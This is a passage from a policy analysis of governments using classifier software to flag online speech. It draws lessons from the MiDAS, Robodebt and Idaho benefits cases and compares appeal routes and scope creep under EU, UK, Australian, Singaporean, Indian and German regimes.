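A government that can afford classifier software can also afford the staff to write reasons, though officials may object that this takes too long. At ten minutes each, reasons for the roughly 290 posts a month that Spain's OBERAXE planned to review would take about 48 hours, and its staff already analyse each post. India's 1,600 requests a day would need about 33 full-time staff.

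### MiDAS, Robodebt and the Idaho budget tool

Benefits agencies have already shown what happens when software makes accusations faster than people can answer them.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $52 million computer system that compared claimants' records and flagged discrepancies. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system then generated a questionnaire, used a tree of fixed rules to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, and started collecting money, all automatically. The system determined that claimants had committed fraud if they didn't return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

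The agency put many of these questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped checking. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in an earlier ruling in the same dispute, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), that most claimants learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline for appeals. The agency didn't answer their calls, and it took money from their wages and tax refunds. State auditors concluded that 93% of 22,000 fraud findings involved no fraud.

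The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases. *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), from Michigan Building Trades, reports that the agency reversed 85% of the accusations and refunded $20.8 million. Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, reports that the 85% applied only to the 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone. A person had been involved to some extent in the other 22,589, and 44% of those findings were wrong, which is about half the error rate of the software alone but still very high.

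Refunds did not undo the damage. Some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, although the system had wrongly accused around 40,000. In the federal lawsuit, the Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that claimants clearly had a right to a hearing before losing money, but it ruled in 2023 that the four remaining plaintiffs had not proved their case against the contractors and agency staff.

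Australia's Robodebt scheme made a simpler mistake. From 2015 it divided people's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who was unemployed for half the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she was on benefits. The government then asked her to prove otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips, and sent her a debt if she couldn't. It demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

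Averaging annual income could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight, so the debts raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme had no legal basis. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019. It agreed to refund or cancel the debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

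The Idaho system set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions. It did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The software began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer on an assessment. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of where she lived.

The state had started with 3,512 records to build this formula, but so many contained errors or gaps that it could use only 733. One record listed a budget of $24 million for a single participant. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they never checked. While staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with bad budgets were more likely to ask, so this figure doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate. It was still cause for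 concern, but the state abolished reconsideration.

The appeals that remained were very hard to use. People had to show a need relating to "health and safety", a term no rule defined, and managers gave no explanation to those they turned down. People could look at the assessment booklet but could not use it as evidence, because the publisher was worried about its copyright. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal.

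Judge Winmill applied *Mathews* and found that both the appeals and the unreliable tool violated due process. He ordered the state to produce plans for better testing, a written standard, access to the booklet and a suitable helper for every appeal. The state later promised a new tool in a settlement. Meanwhile, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011.

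The state still doesn't have the new tool. It chose an assessment whose publisher refused to release the manual. In 2023 another judge told the state to disclose the manual in appeals or find another supplier (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*), and the publisher then withdrew. In 2025 the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* for missing a June 2022 deadline, though Winmill called part of its defence a close call. That September the state was still explaining how it would choose a replacement. A ministry that plans to buy a classifier should settle what it may disclose before it signs the contract.

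### How a flagged post differs from a stopped payment

People notice when their benefits stop. The agency knows their name and address, a particular decision caused the loss, and money can compensate for much of it. A flagged speaker may be anonymous or live abroad and may not know that an official was involved, and the decision may have been partly the platform's. Courts in the benefits cases could start from a protected interest in payments, while a speaker may spend years arguing about whether the state has done anything to her.

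A content classifier's errors are also harder to verify. A payslip can settle what someone earned in a particular fortnight, but two honest officials can read the same post and disagree about whether it is hateful, so no review could establish with the same confidence that 93% of hate flags were wrong. Readers also lose access when a lawful post is removed, and a hearing for the speaker gives them no chance to object.

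Fair procedure is still just as important for speech. The problem is probably worse there than in the benefits cases, because the Michigan claimants eventually found out they had been flagged, while people whose speech is flagged may never find out.

### Why one successful appeal doesn't correct the model

When a speaker wins an appeal, the official restores her post, but the classifier keeps the same weights, threshold and training labels, so it will still flag other people for the same phrase. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 999 wrong flags. If 2% of those speakers appealed and all of them won, 20 posts would be restored and 979 would stay down.

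An authority can even protect a bad system by accepting its losses in individual appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, ruled in several Robodebt cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and so avoided the risk of a binding ruling from a higher court. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and Robodebt continued for two more years after those claimants won.

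To correct the system, the authority first has to find the cause of the mistake, which might be a wrong label, a vague line in the labelling guide or a threshold that is too low. It then has to search its records for other posts affected by the same fault, restore them and tell the people who posted them, including those who never complained. It can do this only if it kept a log for each post. Engineers also have to test the corrected version before officials rely on it, because a change that stops the software from flagging quoted slurs may also let through slurs used as abuse.

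Under the Idaho settlement, the state stopped using its formula to cut people's budgets because it could not repair the formula quickly. A court could similarly tell an authority to stop removing posts in one harm category until tests show that the classifier works there, while leaving the rest of the system running.

Someone has to be able to ask for these protections. A speaker whose post is restored usually has no more reason to sue, and in *Trump v CASA* (2025) the US Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people outside the case. Class actions remain available, and the Idaho plaintiffs used one. But lawyers can't easily assemble a class when its members don't know that software flagged them and the only list of them may be the authority's own log.

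## Appeal routes under five online-safety laws

A speaker who knows that officials flagged her post still has to find someone with the power to hear her appeal. In the EU that may be a private dispute body, in Australia a tribunal, in Singapore the High Court and in India a committee of civil servants. In Britain she may be able to complain only to the company that blocked her. The table compares one main procedure from each place.

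| | EU: Digital Services Act | UK: technology notices | Australia: abuse of adults | Singapore: falsehoods law | India: section 69A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the harm? | EU and national legislation, or the platform's terms | Parliament, through terrorism and child abuse offences | Parliament, in a test of intent and offensiveness | Parliament sets the test; a minister identifies the falsehood | Parliament, in a list of grounds such as public order |
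| Who detects it? | Users, trusted flaggers, authorities and platforms | Software that the company runs | The person targeted, who complains | Government ministries | Ministries and state governments |
| Who decides? | The authority on an order, the platform on a notice | Ofcom on the software, the company on each post | The eSafety Commissioner | A minister | The IT ministry, after a committee's advice |
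| Is the speaker told? | Yes, by the platform, with some exceptions | Only by the company | The regulator has no general duty to tell her | Yes, if the direction is addressed to her | Officials must try, but often don't |
| Who hears an appeal? | Courts on orders; the platform and then a dispute body on its own decisions | The Upper Tribunal on the notice, the company on a post | eSafety, then a tribunal | The minister, then the High Court | A government committee, or a high court |
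| How fast? | Dispute bodies have 90 days, or 180 in complex cases | Outsiders get three months to seek permission; no deadline for a ruling | Over 15 months in the Elston case | About nine days to a first hearing | The review committee meets at least every two months |
| Can it examine the classifier? | A court could; a dispute body can't demand an authority's records | Yes, when it reviews Ofcom's choice of software | Yes, as evidence, but it judges the post afresh | Only if that helps to prove one of three grounds | A high court could, if it gets the file |

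In four of these procedures, the appeal concerns a particular post and may never include a review of the software that found it, while the British appeal concerns the software and can't restore anyone's post.

### Orders, notices and complaints in the EU

The Digital Services Act relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content, so a post can be illegal in Germany and legal in Ireland.

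Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets requirements for orders to remove content, though the power to issue them must come from another law. An order must identify the content, cite the rule it breaks, explain why the content breaks it, and say how the platform and the speaker can seek redress. The platform must give the speaker the reasons no later than when it acts on the order, unless the authority sets another time. The speaker can challenge the order in the national courts, so how long this takes depends on the country.

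These are good rules for a single order, but Article 9 doesn't require the authority to mention that software found the post. A ministry could have its classifier fill in a template with the link, the criminal provision and a standard paragraph of reasons, and the platform would have little basis for objecting to the order's form. Nobody would find out whether the reasons fitted the post unless somebody went to court.

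The speaker learns less when the authority sends a notice instead of an order. If the platform removes her post, Article 17 requires it to send her a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the rule, whether it acted on a notice, and any automated means used in the decision. But the platform names whoever sent the notice only where that is strictly necessary. Suppose a Spanish ministry's software finds a post, an employee reports it as any user would, and a TikTok moderator removes it. The speaker would learn that someone had reported her post, but probably not that it was a ministry. She probably wouldn't learn that software had found the post either, because the duty to disclose automation seems aimed at the platform's own tools.

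National regulators award trusted flagger status to organisations that have relevant expertise and are independent of the platforms. Notices from these organisations get priority. The Act doesn't require them to be independent of the government, and the possible candidates mentioned in its preamble include police units that refer terrorist content. Trusted flaggers must publish a yearly report on how many notices they sent and how the platforms responded. If a flagger sends many imprecise or poorly supported notices, platforms must tell the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the status.

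That is the closest any of the five laws comes to penalizing poor precision, but it depends on platforms noticing the mistakes. A platform that removes everything a ministry flags has no errors to report unless speakers complain and win.

Speakers can complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The smallest platforms are exempt. Speakers who lose can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. They pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fee if they win. The result doesn't bind the platform, and speakers can still sue.

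This is the only one of the five appeal systems that legislators designed for huge numbers of decisions. It is weak as a check on government because the platform is the only opposing party. The authority that sent the notice takes no part, so nobody can make it produce a score, a threshold or the log for the post, and it may never learn that it was wrong.

The EU's separate regulation on terrorist content is stricter, giving a platform one hour to remove a post after an order. If the order comes from another member state, the speaker has 48 hours after learning of it to ask the authority in the platform's home state to examine it, and that authority must answer within 72 hours. But the issuing authority can delay notice to the speaker for six weeks, and then for another six, to protect an investigation.

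### Technology notices in Britain

Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person and send the company a warning notice before it can use its section 121 power to impose accredited technology. According to A&O Shearman, the company receives the report with the warning so it can dispute the findings before Ofcom decides. The company can then comply by using the technology alone or together with human moderators, so the software can block posts without any person having to review them first.

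Software must meet minimum standards of accuracy before Ofcom can accredit it. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out the draft standards it published in May (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse). An assessor grades the developer's evidence on a list of questions, giving five points for robust evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations and none for missing or misleading evidence. The software needs 80% of the available points on performance metrics and 40% on every other objective. It also needs 60% on each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

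If Ofcom set five questions on performance metrics, a developer could get full marks on four, leave the fifth blank and still reach 80%. The larger problem is that the draft sets no maximum false-positive rate. Developers have to measure the rate and show that the results make the software suitable for its intended setting, but the assessor has wide discretion over what counts as suitable.

The National Crime Agency suggested testing detection software on data with a stated ratio of innocent to illegal content. Ofcom didn't require one, although it expects the software to work mostly on innocent content. Leaving the ratio open makes developers' figures hard to compare. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing. Ofcom argues that accreditation is only the first step. Before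 it issues a notice, it must still find that the software is necessary and proportionate for the particular service, and it may test whether the software is compatible with that service.

The draft requires the software's decisions to be understandable to Ofcom or a company likely to use the software, but it has no provision for explaining a decision to the speaker.

Ofcom had issued no notices under the scheme when it reported to Parliament in February 2026, because ministers had not yet approved any standards (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026)). The government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, on 4 September.

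Section 168 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets anyone with a sufficient interest appeal against a notice to the Upper Tribunal, although everyone except the company needs permission first. The tribunal applies judicial review principles and can either dismiss the appeal or quash the notice and send the decision back to Ofcom. A speaker could therefore argue that Ofcom ignored evidence of wrong flags, and the tribunal could examine that evidence, but it couldn't order the company to restore her video.

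Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Ofcom sends the notice only to the company but publishes details so that others can seek to appeal, according to the Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal) Rules 2008* (2026). Ofcom wanted outsiders to apply within one month of publication. The committee, which writes the tribunal's rules, decided in August to allow three months, according to its *Reply to Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal)* (2026).

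A notice can last for up to 36 months. If the software blocks a war reporter's footage in month ten, she will need the tribunal to extend the deadline for appeal, because she had no reason to appeal when Ofcom published the notice. The tribunal has the power to extend it, and this seems like a clear case for doing so.

Ofcom asked that the winner be able to recover its legal costs, and the committee at first agreed that the tribunal should have wider discretion over costs. It changed its mind because Ofcom can cover its litigation costs through fees on the companies it regulates. Losing appellants will therefore normally pay Ofcom's costs only if they behaved unreasonably.

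She has to complain to the company about the blocked footage itself, so the company would judge its own use of software that the regulator had ordered it to install. Under Part 7 of the Act, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, a notice *may* require an effective complaints procedure for users whose content the company takes down. Another part of the Act already requires social media services to accept such complaints, so she should have some route even if Ofcom's notice omits this requirement.

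### The Elston ruling in Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a platform to remove online abuse of an adult, normally within 24 hours, but only after someone has complained to both the platform and eSafety. A classifier therefore couldn't start this procedure alone. eSafety can act on its own initiative against some other material, such as child abuse images.

The leading case began on 28 February 2024, when Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner against gender transition for children, linked on X to a *Daily Mail* article about a World Health Organization panel on transgender health. The article was mostly about one panel member, Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man. Elston called Cook a woman and wrote that people who belong in psychiatric wards were writing guidelines for others who belong there.

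After Cook complained, eSafety informally asked X to review the post, and X replied that the post broke none of its rules. On 22 March eSafety issued a removal notice, and X blocked the post in Australia. X and Elston both asked for a review. Deputy President O'Donovan of the Administrative Review Tribunal decided in their favour on 1 July 2025 (*Decision and Reasons for Decision*, 2025).

The statute mainly requires that an ordinary reasonable person would find the post menacing, harassing or offensive, and would conclude that its author likely intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult. Serious harm includes serious distress, but not ordinary grief, fear or anger. The tribunal readily found the post offensive, so the outcome depended on intent.

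eSafety argued for a quick reading, of the kind courts use in defamation cases. On its view, the decision-maker should consider little beyond the post, the linked article and Elston's profile. The tribunal disagreed and held that any evidence counts if it sheds light on what the author intended. X's lawyers had given a good example. "I'll see you in Melbourne tonight, darling" looks harmless until one knows that the sender is a domestic abuser and the recipient is hiding in Melbourne.

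The tribunal also held that "likely" means more probable than not. eSafety had argued that a real chance was enough.

On the evidence, Elston hadn't heard of Cook before reading the article, and he describes every transgender person by their sex at birth. He tagged the World Health Organization in the post, but he didn't tag Cook or otherwise bring it to Cook's attention. He wrote only one post and didn't try to organise a mass attack. The tribunal thought he didn't care whether he distressed Cook, but it held that indifference doesn't amount to intent and set the notice aside.

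Someone with hundreds of thousands of followers can badly hurt a stranger through indifference, and the stranger has no remedy under this scheme. But Parliament chose a test of intent, and the tribunal thought that without it the provision would become a broad censorship tool based on people's emotional reactions.

Two parts of the ruling suggest that such decisions would be hard to automate. O'Donovan wrote that a reader who knew only the post might be able to find that Elston intended serious harm. The wider evidence led to a different finding, and a classifier that scores text wouldn't have had that evidence. eSafety's social media expert, Timothy Graham, conceded that nobody can determine a poster's intent from the content of the post or any other data on the platform.

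The tribunal accepted that the law allows fast, impressionistic first decisions, because people can challenge them later with more evidence. Parliament had added an internal review to the bill after a Senate committee received a complaint that speakers would get neither notice nor a hearing. A classifier could fit fairly easily into the first stage, provided that the second stage actually happens.

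eSafety told OUTinPerth that this was the first tribunal review of a decision in which it had found the criteria met. The review came more than three years after the Act took effect. The case lasted over 15 months and included a five-day hearing. During that time, Elston posted about Cook another 31 times, and those posts got more than 6.6 million views.

The tribunal decides the matter afresh instead of looking for defects in eSafety's reasoning. A speaker can win without learning anything about the software that flagged her, which is a great advantage over judicial review. The disadvantage is that the tribunal doesn't have to find out why the software was wrong. This route may not be open when eSafety sends only an informal request, because eSafety reworded its template after the tribunal's ruling in *Baumgarten*.

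### Correction directions and the new commission in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 lets any minister act against a false statement of fact if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. Ministers usually issue a correction direction, which leaves the post up but requires its author to add a notice saying that it contains a falsehood and linking to the government's version. They can also order a post's removal or make a platform show the correction.

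A direction must identify the false statement. If a classifier gave a post 0.9 for "misinformation", the score wouldn't show which claim is false, so an official would still have to find the claim and check the facts.

The recipient first asks the minister to cancel the direction, then appeals to the High Court. When the law passed, the government said a case could reach a judge in about nine days. The direction stays in force in the meantime. The court can set it aside on three grounds: the recipient didn't communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or isn't a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible.

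In 2020 two High Court judges disagreed about who bears the burden of proof in appeals under Singapore's law. One judge put it on the minister, in a case about the opposition Singapore Democratic Party's claims of job losses among local professionals. The other put it on the news site The Online Citizen, which had reported a Malaysian group's allegation that Singapore's prison officers used a brutal method in executions.

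The Court of Appeal settled in *The Online Citizen v Attorney-General* (2021) that the recipient has to prove one of the grounds on the balance of probabilities. The rule has some merit, since a publisher ought to have some basis for a factual claim before making it, and people who appeal generally have to prove their case. But the execution story shows how hard this can be, because the prison service knows what happens in its execution chamber and a website has no way to find out.

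The Democratic Party won part of its appeal, so the burden can be met. But the party didn't get a final decision until almost 22 months after the directions, which makes the nine days less impressive.

If a classifier selected the cases, the burden of proof would also determine what happens to its mistakes. Suppose a ministry issued 1,000 directions based on a classifier's flags and half were wrong. Each of those 500 authors would have to prove the government wrong separately, and the corrections would stay on the posts of everyone who didn't appeal.

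Singapore's newer law, an act of 2025, focuses on victims. The Online Safety Commission opened under it on 29 June 2026 (Singapore's Ministry of Law, *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*, 2026). The commission began by covering harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment), stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse, and eight more categories will follow (Rajah & Tann, *Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*, 2026). The commissioner can order a platform to remove content (MLex, *Singapore launches Online Safety Commission under new online-harms law*, 2026).

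People who disagree with the commissioner can ask for reconsideration and then go to an appeal panel. Because a victim's report starts the process, the commissioner has at least one person's account of the context. Relying on victims' reports may be harder for some of the later categories, such as incitement of enmity between groups, where there may be no single victim to explain what happened and it would be tempting to use a hate classifier to find cases.

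### Blocking orders and late hearings in India

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on grounds that include national security and public order. Rules from 2009 require officials to make reasonable efforts to identify the speaker or the platform and to give at least 48 hours' notice of a hearing. A committee from several ministries considers the request, and the secretary of the IT ministry approves the block. In an emergency, the secretary can block first but must bring the case to the committee within 48 hours.

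These safeguards helped section 69A survive the challenge in *Shreya Singhal*, but the notice often goes only to the platform, and another rule requires strict confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. A speaker whose account disappears may be unable to get the order that explains why.

Tanul Thakur ran a satirical website that calculated how much dowry a man could demand. The government blocked it in 2018. In May 2022, more than three years later, the Delhi High Court told the ministry to give him the blocking order and a hearing.

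A 2026 case moved much faster. Prateek Sharma runs the X account @DrNimoYadav, which has about 1.36 million followers. On 19 March, X told him that it had withheld the whole account in India because of a blocking order issued the day before. He went to court, and on 30 March X produced a redacted copy of the order. On 27 March, the government had offered him a hearing before the committee if he sent a valid identity card.

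In the Delhi High Court's *Prateek Sharma versus Union of India and Ors* (2026), Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav ordered X on 6 April to restore the account immediately but keep the disputed posts blocked until the committee had considered them. Sharma had to answer the government's letter within 12 hours and appear before the committee in person. The judge didn't decide whether the original order was lawful.

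This sensible compromise narrowed the restriction from the whole account to the posts that had caused the trouble. A classifier might easily create the same problem if officials blocked everything a person had written because of a few flagged posts. But Sharma went to court with a team of lawyers to get his account back, 18 days after losing it. He also had to identify himself to the government he was disputing with, which a pseudonymous critic may be unwilling to do.

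The committee that hears a blocked speaker's case is part of the process that imposed the block. A separate review committee of senior officials meets at least once every two months and can lift a block, but it is also part of the government. For any further appeal, the speaker has to petition a high court.

The deadline under the government's other procedure, which the Sahyog portal uses, fell from 36 hours to three in February 2026. Platforms now have two hours instead of 24 to act on complaints about intimate images, and seven days instead of 15 for most other user complaints. Two hours makes sense for a stolen intimate photograph, but three hours gives a platform no realistic chance to ask whoever wrote a disputed political post what they meant.

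Users can appeal a platform's handling of a complaint to government-appointed grievance appellate committees, which aim to decide within 30 days. The committees review the platform's decision, so they are poorly suited to hearing arguments that the government's notice was wrong.

### When software supplies the cases

For Singapore's directions, a minister has to name a falsehood; for Australia's notices on adult abuse, a victim has to complain; for India's section 69A blocks, a committee has to meet; and for the EU's orders, an official has to write reasons. This work on each case limits the number of decisions and gives the appeal body something to examine. A state classifier removes most of the work of finding cases, but appealing still takes as much work as before.

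If a classifier led to 1,000 removal orders a day and 2% of the speakers appealed, there would be 7,300 appeals a year. The Elston hearing took five days, but most cases would be simpler. At half a day each, a tribunal would need about 18 members, each hearing only these appeals for 200 days a year.

Since November 2025, a very senior official in each government in India has had to review its removal notices under the faster procedure every month, to check that they were necessary and proportionate. If a state asked platforms to remove 5,000 items a month, about a tenth of the recent national total, its reviewer would need more than 80 hours a month to read them at one minute each, while also running a department.

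Some rulings affect more than one post. If eSafety follows the tribunal's view that "likely" means probable, it will have to meet a higher standard in every later notice about the abuse of an adult. Rulings on what a category means can also help engineers correct a classifier, but a finding that one particular post was a joke helps them very little.

Appeals also don't provide the evidence needed to judge a classifier, because they don't show how often it is wrong. A tribunal that upholds all 20 appeals it hears over satire knows that those 20 flags were wrong, but not whether they came from 25 flags or 25,000. None of the five laws requires an authority to tell the tribunal the total.

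## How use spreads to new content, data and agencies

An appeal reviews how a classifier handled one post. By the time a tribunal rules, the authority may be running the same software on other material or sending the software's flags to another agency. This can happen without anyone planning it. A department buys a tool for one problem, the tool works reasonably well, and the department already has the contract, servers and trained staff when the next problem arises.

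### Five changes that can be checked

Critics call the spread of a classifier to new uses "scope creep", but the term can cover almost any change they dislike. Outsiders can test the criticism if critics specify what the authority changed: it added a harm category, lowered a threshold, searched a new source of data, shared flags with a new recipient, or attached a heavier consequence to a flag.

All five changes take little work once the software exists. Adding a new category takes some labelled examples, or an extra paragraph of instructions if the classifier is a large language model. Faculty extended its Islamic State classifier to al-Qaeda this way, and few people would object to that. An engineer can also quickly lower the threshold for flagging content by changing a single number, even if the change produces thousands more wrong flags.

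Operators usually add new data by connecting a classifier to another platform, as KIVI's operators have done several times. Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), a briefing from the state's government, explains that KIVI can also widen a search by itself. When it finds suspicious content on a website, it follows the site's links and searches those pages too. A new recipient needs only a login or an email address.

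A government can attach heavier consequences to a classifier's output without changing the software. Spain, for example, could penalise platforms over HODIO's ranking using counts much like those FARO already produces. The error rate stays the same but each error does more harm, so software that is good enough to suggest what an official should read may be far too inaccurate to decide who gets deported.

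A government that amends a statute has to write the change down, date it and win a vote. Opponents can object, and a court can check whether the new text is constitutional. Legislatures often pass bad laws this way, and an extension made openly may do more harm than one made quietly, but people can at least find out about it. An authority can usually make any of the five changes without a vote unless its statute describes the system narrowly.

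### KIVI and the intelligence services

Germany has a federal domestic intelligence service and one in each state, which watch groups they suspect of extremism. In late June 2026 the newspaper *Die Welt* reported that the media authorities were cooperating with these services in their work with KIVI. Wagner, the AfD politician in North Rhine-Westphalia, repeated the main points in his question to the state government, relying on a summary by the news site Apollo News.

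Three states confirmed some contact between media authorities and intelligence services. Bavaria's interior ministry spoke of exchanging information when a case called for it. Hamburg said its intelligence service and media authority were partners in a network of public bodies against right-wing extremism, and Baden-Württemberg confirmed a "regular and close exchange". Other states denied cooperating or declined to give details, citing secrecy. None of the three confirmations that Wagner quotes mentions KIVI data. The claim that KIVI's results went quietly to intelligence services without an explicit legal basis comes from an unnamed informant.

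The media authorities' joint body didn't expressly deny it. It replied that the authorities work "formally" with the institutions they need to carry out their legal duties. That reply is rather evasive, though a joint body may not know everything that 14 separate authorities do. The authorities also reject the charge of blanket surveillance and maintain that KIVI only looks for potentially illegal content.

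The parliamentary questions about this came from the AfD, which is itself in conflict with the intelligence services. Thuringia's service has classed the party's state branch as proven extremist since 2021. That doesn't make the questions improper, but their premises aren't evidence. Wagner asserts in the title of one question that the authorities pass KIVI's results to intelligence services, which is the point in dispute.

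The clearest answer came from Thuringia's government on 19 August 2026. In Thüringer Landtag's *KIVI und der Verfassungsschutz* (2026), it answered "no" when asked whether the state's media authority and intelligence service exchange KIVI findings, whether anyone had sent findings connected with Thuringia to any German domestic intelligence service, and whether the media authority belongs to a network with such services. It also denied that intelligence officers supply search terms, accounts or links for KIVI. These inputs matter as much as the findings, because an intelligence service that supplied them would be choosing where a media regulator looks.

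The denial covers only Thuringia, and it describes what happens more than what the law allows. When the AfD members asked which kinds of KIVI data the media authority *may* send to intelligence services, the government answered that it would examine any necessary transfer case by case under data protection law, and named no rule against such transfers. The media authority logs access and documents transfers, but it also supervises both itself.

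A second answer of the same date, Thüringer Landtag's *„Künstliche Intelligenz vigilare“ (KIVI)* (2026), shows that the media authority sent 20 suspected crimes directly to the state's chief prosecutors from 2022 to 2024, 16 of which KIVI had found. Between 2022 and 2025, state police also handled 46 politically motivated cases that various media authorities had reported through the federal police. These numbers are small, and prosecutors are an obvious recipient for suspected crimes. But the media authority keeps no general statistics on what it passes to other state bodies, which makes the flat denial about intelligence a little harder to verify.

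We can't tell from Thuringia's answers what happens in the three states that confirmed contact. Klecker asked Baden-Württemberg's government how many reports its intelligence service had received from the media authority, and whether the service hands over lists of the groups it observes. So far the public evidence shows that some authorities talk to intelligence services, but not that the services receive KIVI's output.

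### A legal basis for KIVI

The German states have drafted a rule for KIVI that would narrow its use in some ways and widen it in others. The draft treaty in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag briefing adds the rule as section 109a, which the states hope to bring into force on 1 August 2027.

Under the draft section, once staff have confirmed a concrete suspicion, the authorities may use the personal data only for their own proceedings and may pass it on only to investigate or prosecute listed crimes. That would seem to rule out routine transfers to an intelligence service, since such services don't prosecute anyone. The authorities would have to delete unconfirmed finds at once, and within 30 days at the latest, even if nobody had checked them. They couldn't run searches based on a particular person's data, and they would have to test the software regularly and publish a yearly report.

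But the same section lets the tool examine content behind access restrictions, whereas KIVI does not currently examine closed groups, according to the Thüringer Landtag answer on data transfers. Platforms would also have to provide suitable data interfaces on request, where technically and economically reasonable. This considerable extension is set out in a public, numbered paragraph that politicians can strike out.

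Some politicians want to reject the whole treaty, which also covers media ownership, political advertising and EU media law. In November 2026 the AfD and the BSW, a left-wing populist party, announced that they would reject it in a committee of Saxony-Anhalt's parliament, according to Landtagsfraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Sachsen-Anhalt's *AfD und BSW blockieren Medienmodernisierung*, a press release from their Green opponents. NachDenkSeiten's *Geheimniskrämerei um Änderung des Medienstaatsvertrags auch ohne Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) relays a report that the states' broadcasting commission then changed the draft so that it no longer needs every parliament's approval. A state that stayed outside would presumably keep using KIVI under its existing general powers, without the new ban on other uses, which would not help a party that objects to KIVI's reach.

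### Britain's disinformation unit

The British unit has taken on new subjects over time. It dates from 2019, when the culture department was worried about disinformation around elections. *Ministry of Truth*, a campaign page from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, dates the unit in its current form to March 2020, when it turned to false claims about coronavirus. The unit later took on Russia's invasion of Ukraine as well.

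Big Brother Watch collected government records, partly by helping people request their own data. It found that the unit had monitored criticism of government policy by MPs, journalists and the group's own staff. One "Election Disinformation Report" included the Green MP Caroline Lucas because she had called Boris Johnson a liar. The Rapid Response Unit, a separate team that the government closed in August 2022, monitored opponents of vaccine passports and an Oxford professor who questioned the modelling behind a lockdown.

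The campaign's findings cover five government units, and a critic who appeared in one unit's report may never have interested another. Officials also didn't necessarily ask a platform to remove the material in their reports. Even so, calling a prime minister a liar is ordinary political speech. Including it in a disinformation report stretches the category badly, and officials could do so without any change in statute.

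The UK's Counter Disinformation Unit has some reassuring rules, but it sets them in its own policy, which the Covid-19 Inquiry has published. The policy tells analysts not to search for people by name, build up a picture of private individuals or make decisions about the people who wrote posts. Under the policy, the unit doesn't flag content from journalists, political parties or elected officials. Sustained monitoring of a new subject needs ministerial agreement, and staff must review each collection of data every three to six months. This version of the policy refers to the technology department, which the government created in February 2023, so we can't tell from it what rules applied at the height of the pandemic.

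These limits are sensible, but the government can lift all of them by itself. Each collection has to serve an "identifiable and legitimate policy objective", and the staff checklist accepts another department's objective as well as the unit's own. That requirement would prevent an official from using collection to pursue a private grudge, but it would rule out very few subjects that a minister cares about.

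In 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) points out that the team's policy barely mentions national security and also covers public safety, which leaves plenty of room to monitor domestic arguments. In August 2025 *The Telegraph* reported that the team had monitored criticism of "two-tier policing", the claim that British police treat some groups more leniently than others.

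Use of the unit has also shrunk. Big Brother Watch reports that flags to platforms fell by 95% after it published its investigation in 2023. The group credits its campaign, which probably helped, but the end of the pandemic had also removed a major subject. Its lawyers thought a legal challenge had almost no chance without a person whom the team had demonstrably affected. Under the new policy, the team keeps less personal data. Deleting names protects people's privacy, but it also makes those affected harder to find and removes the evidence they would need to sue.

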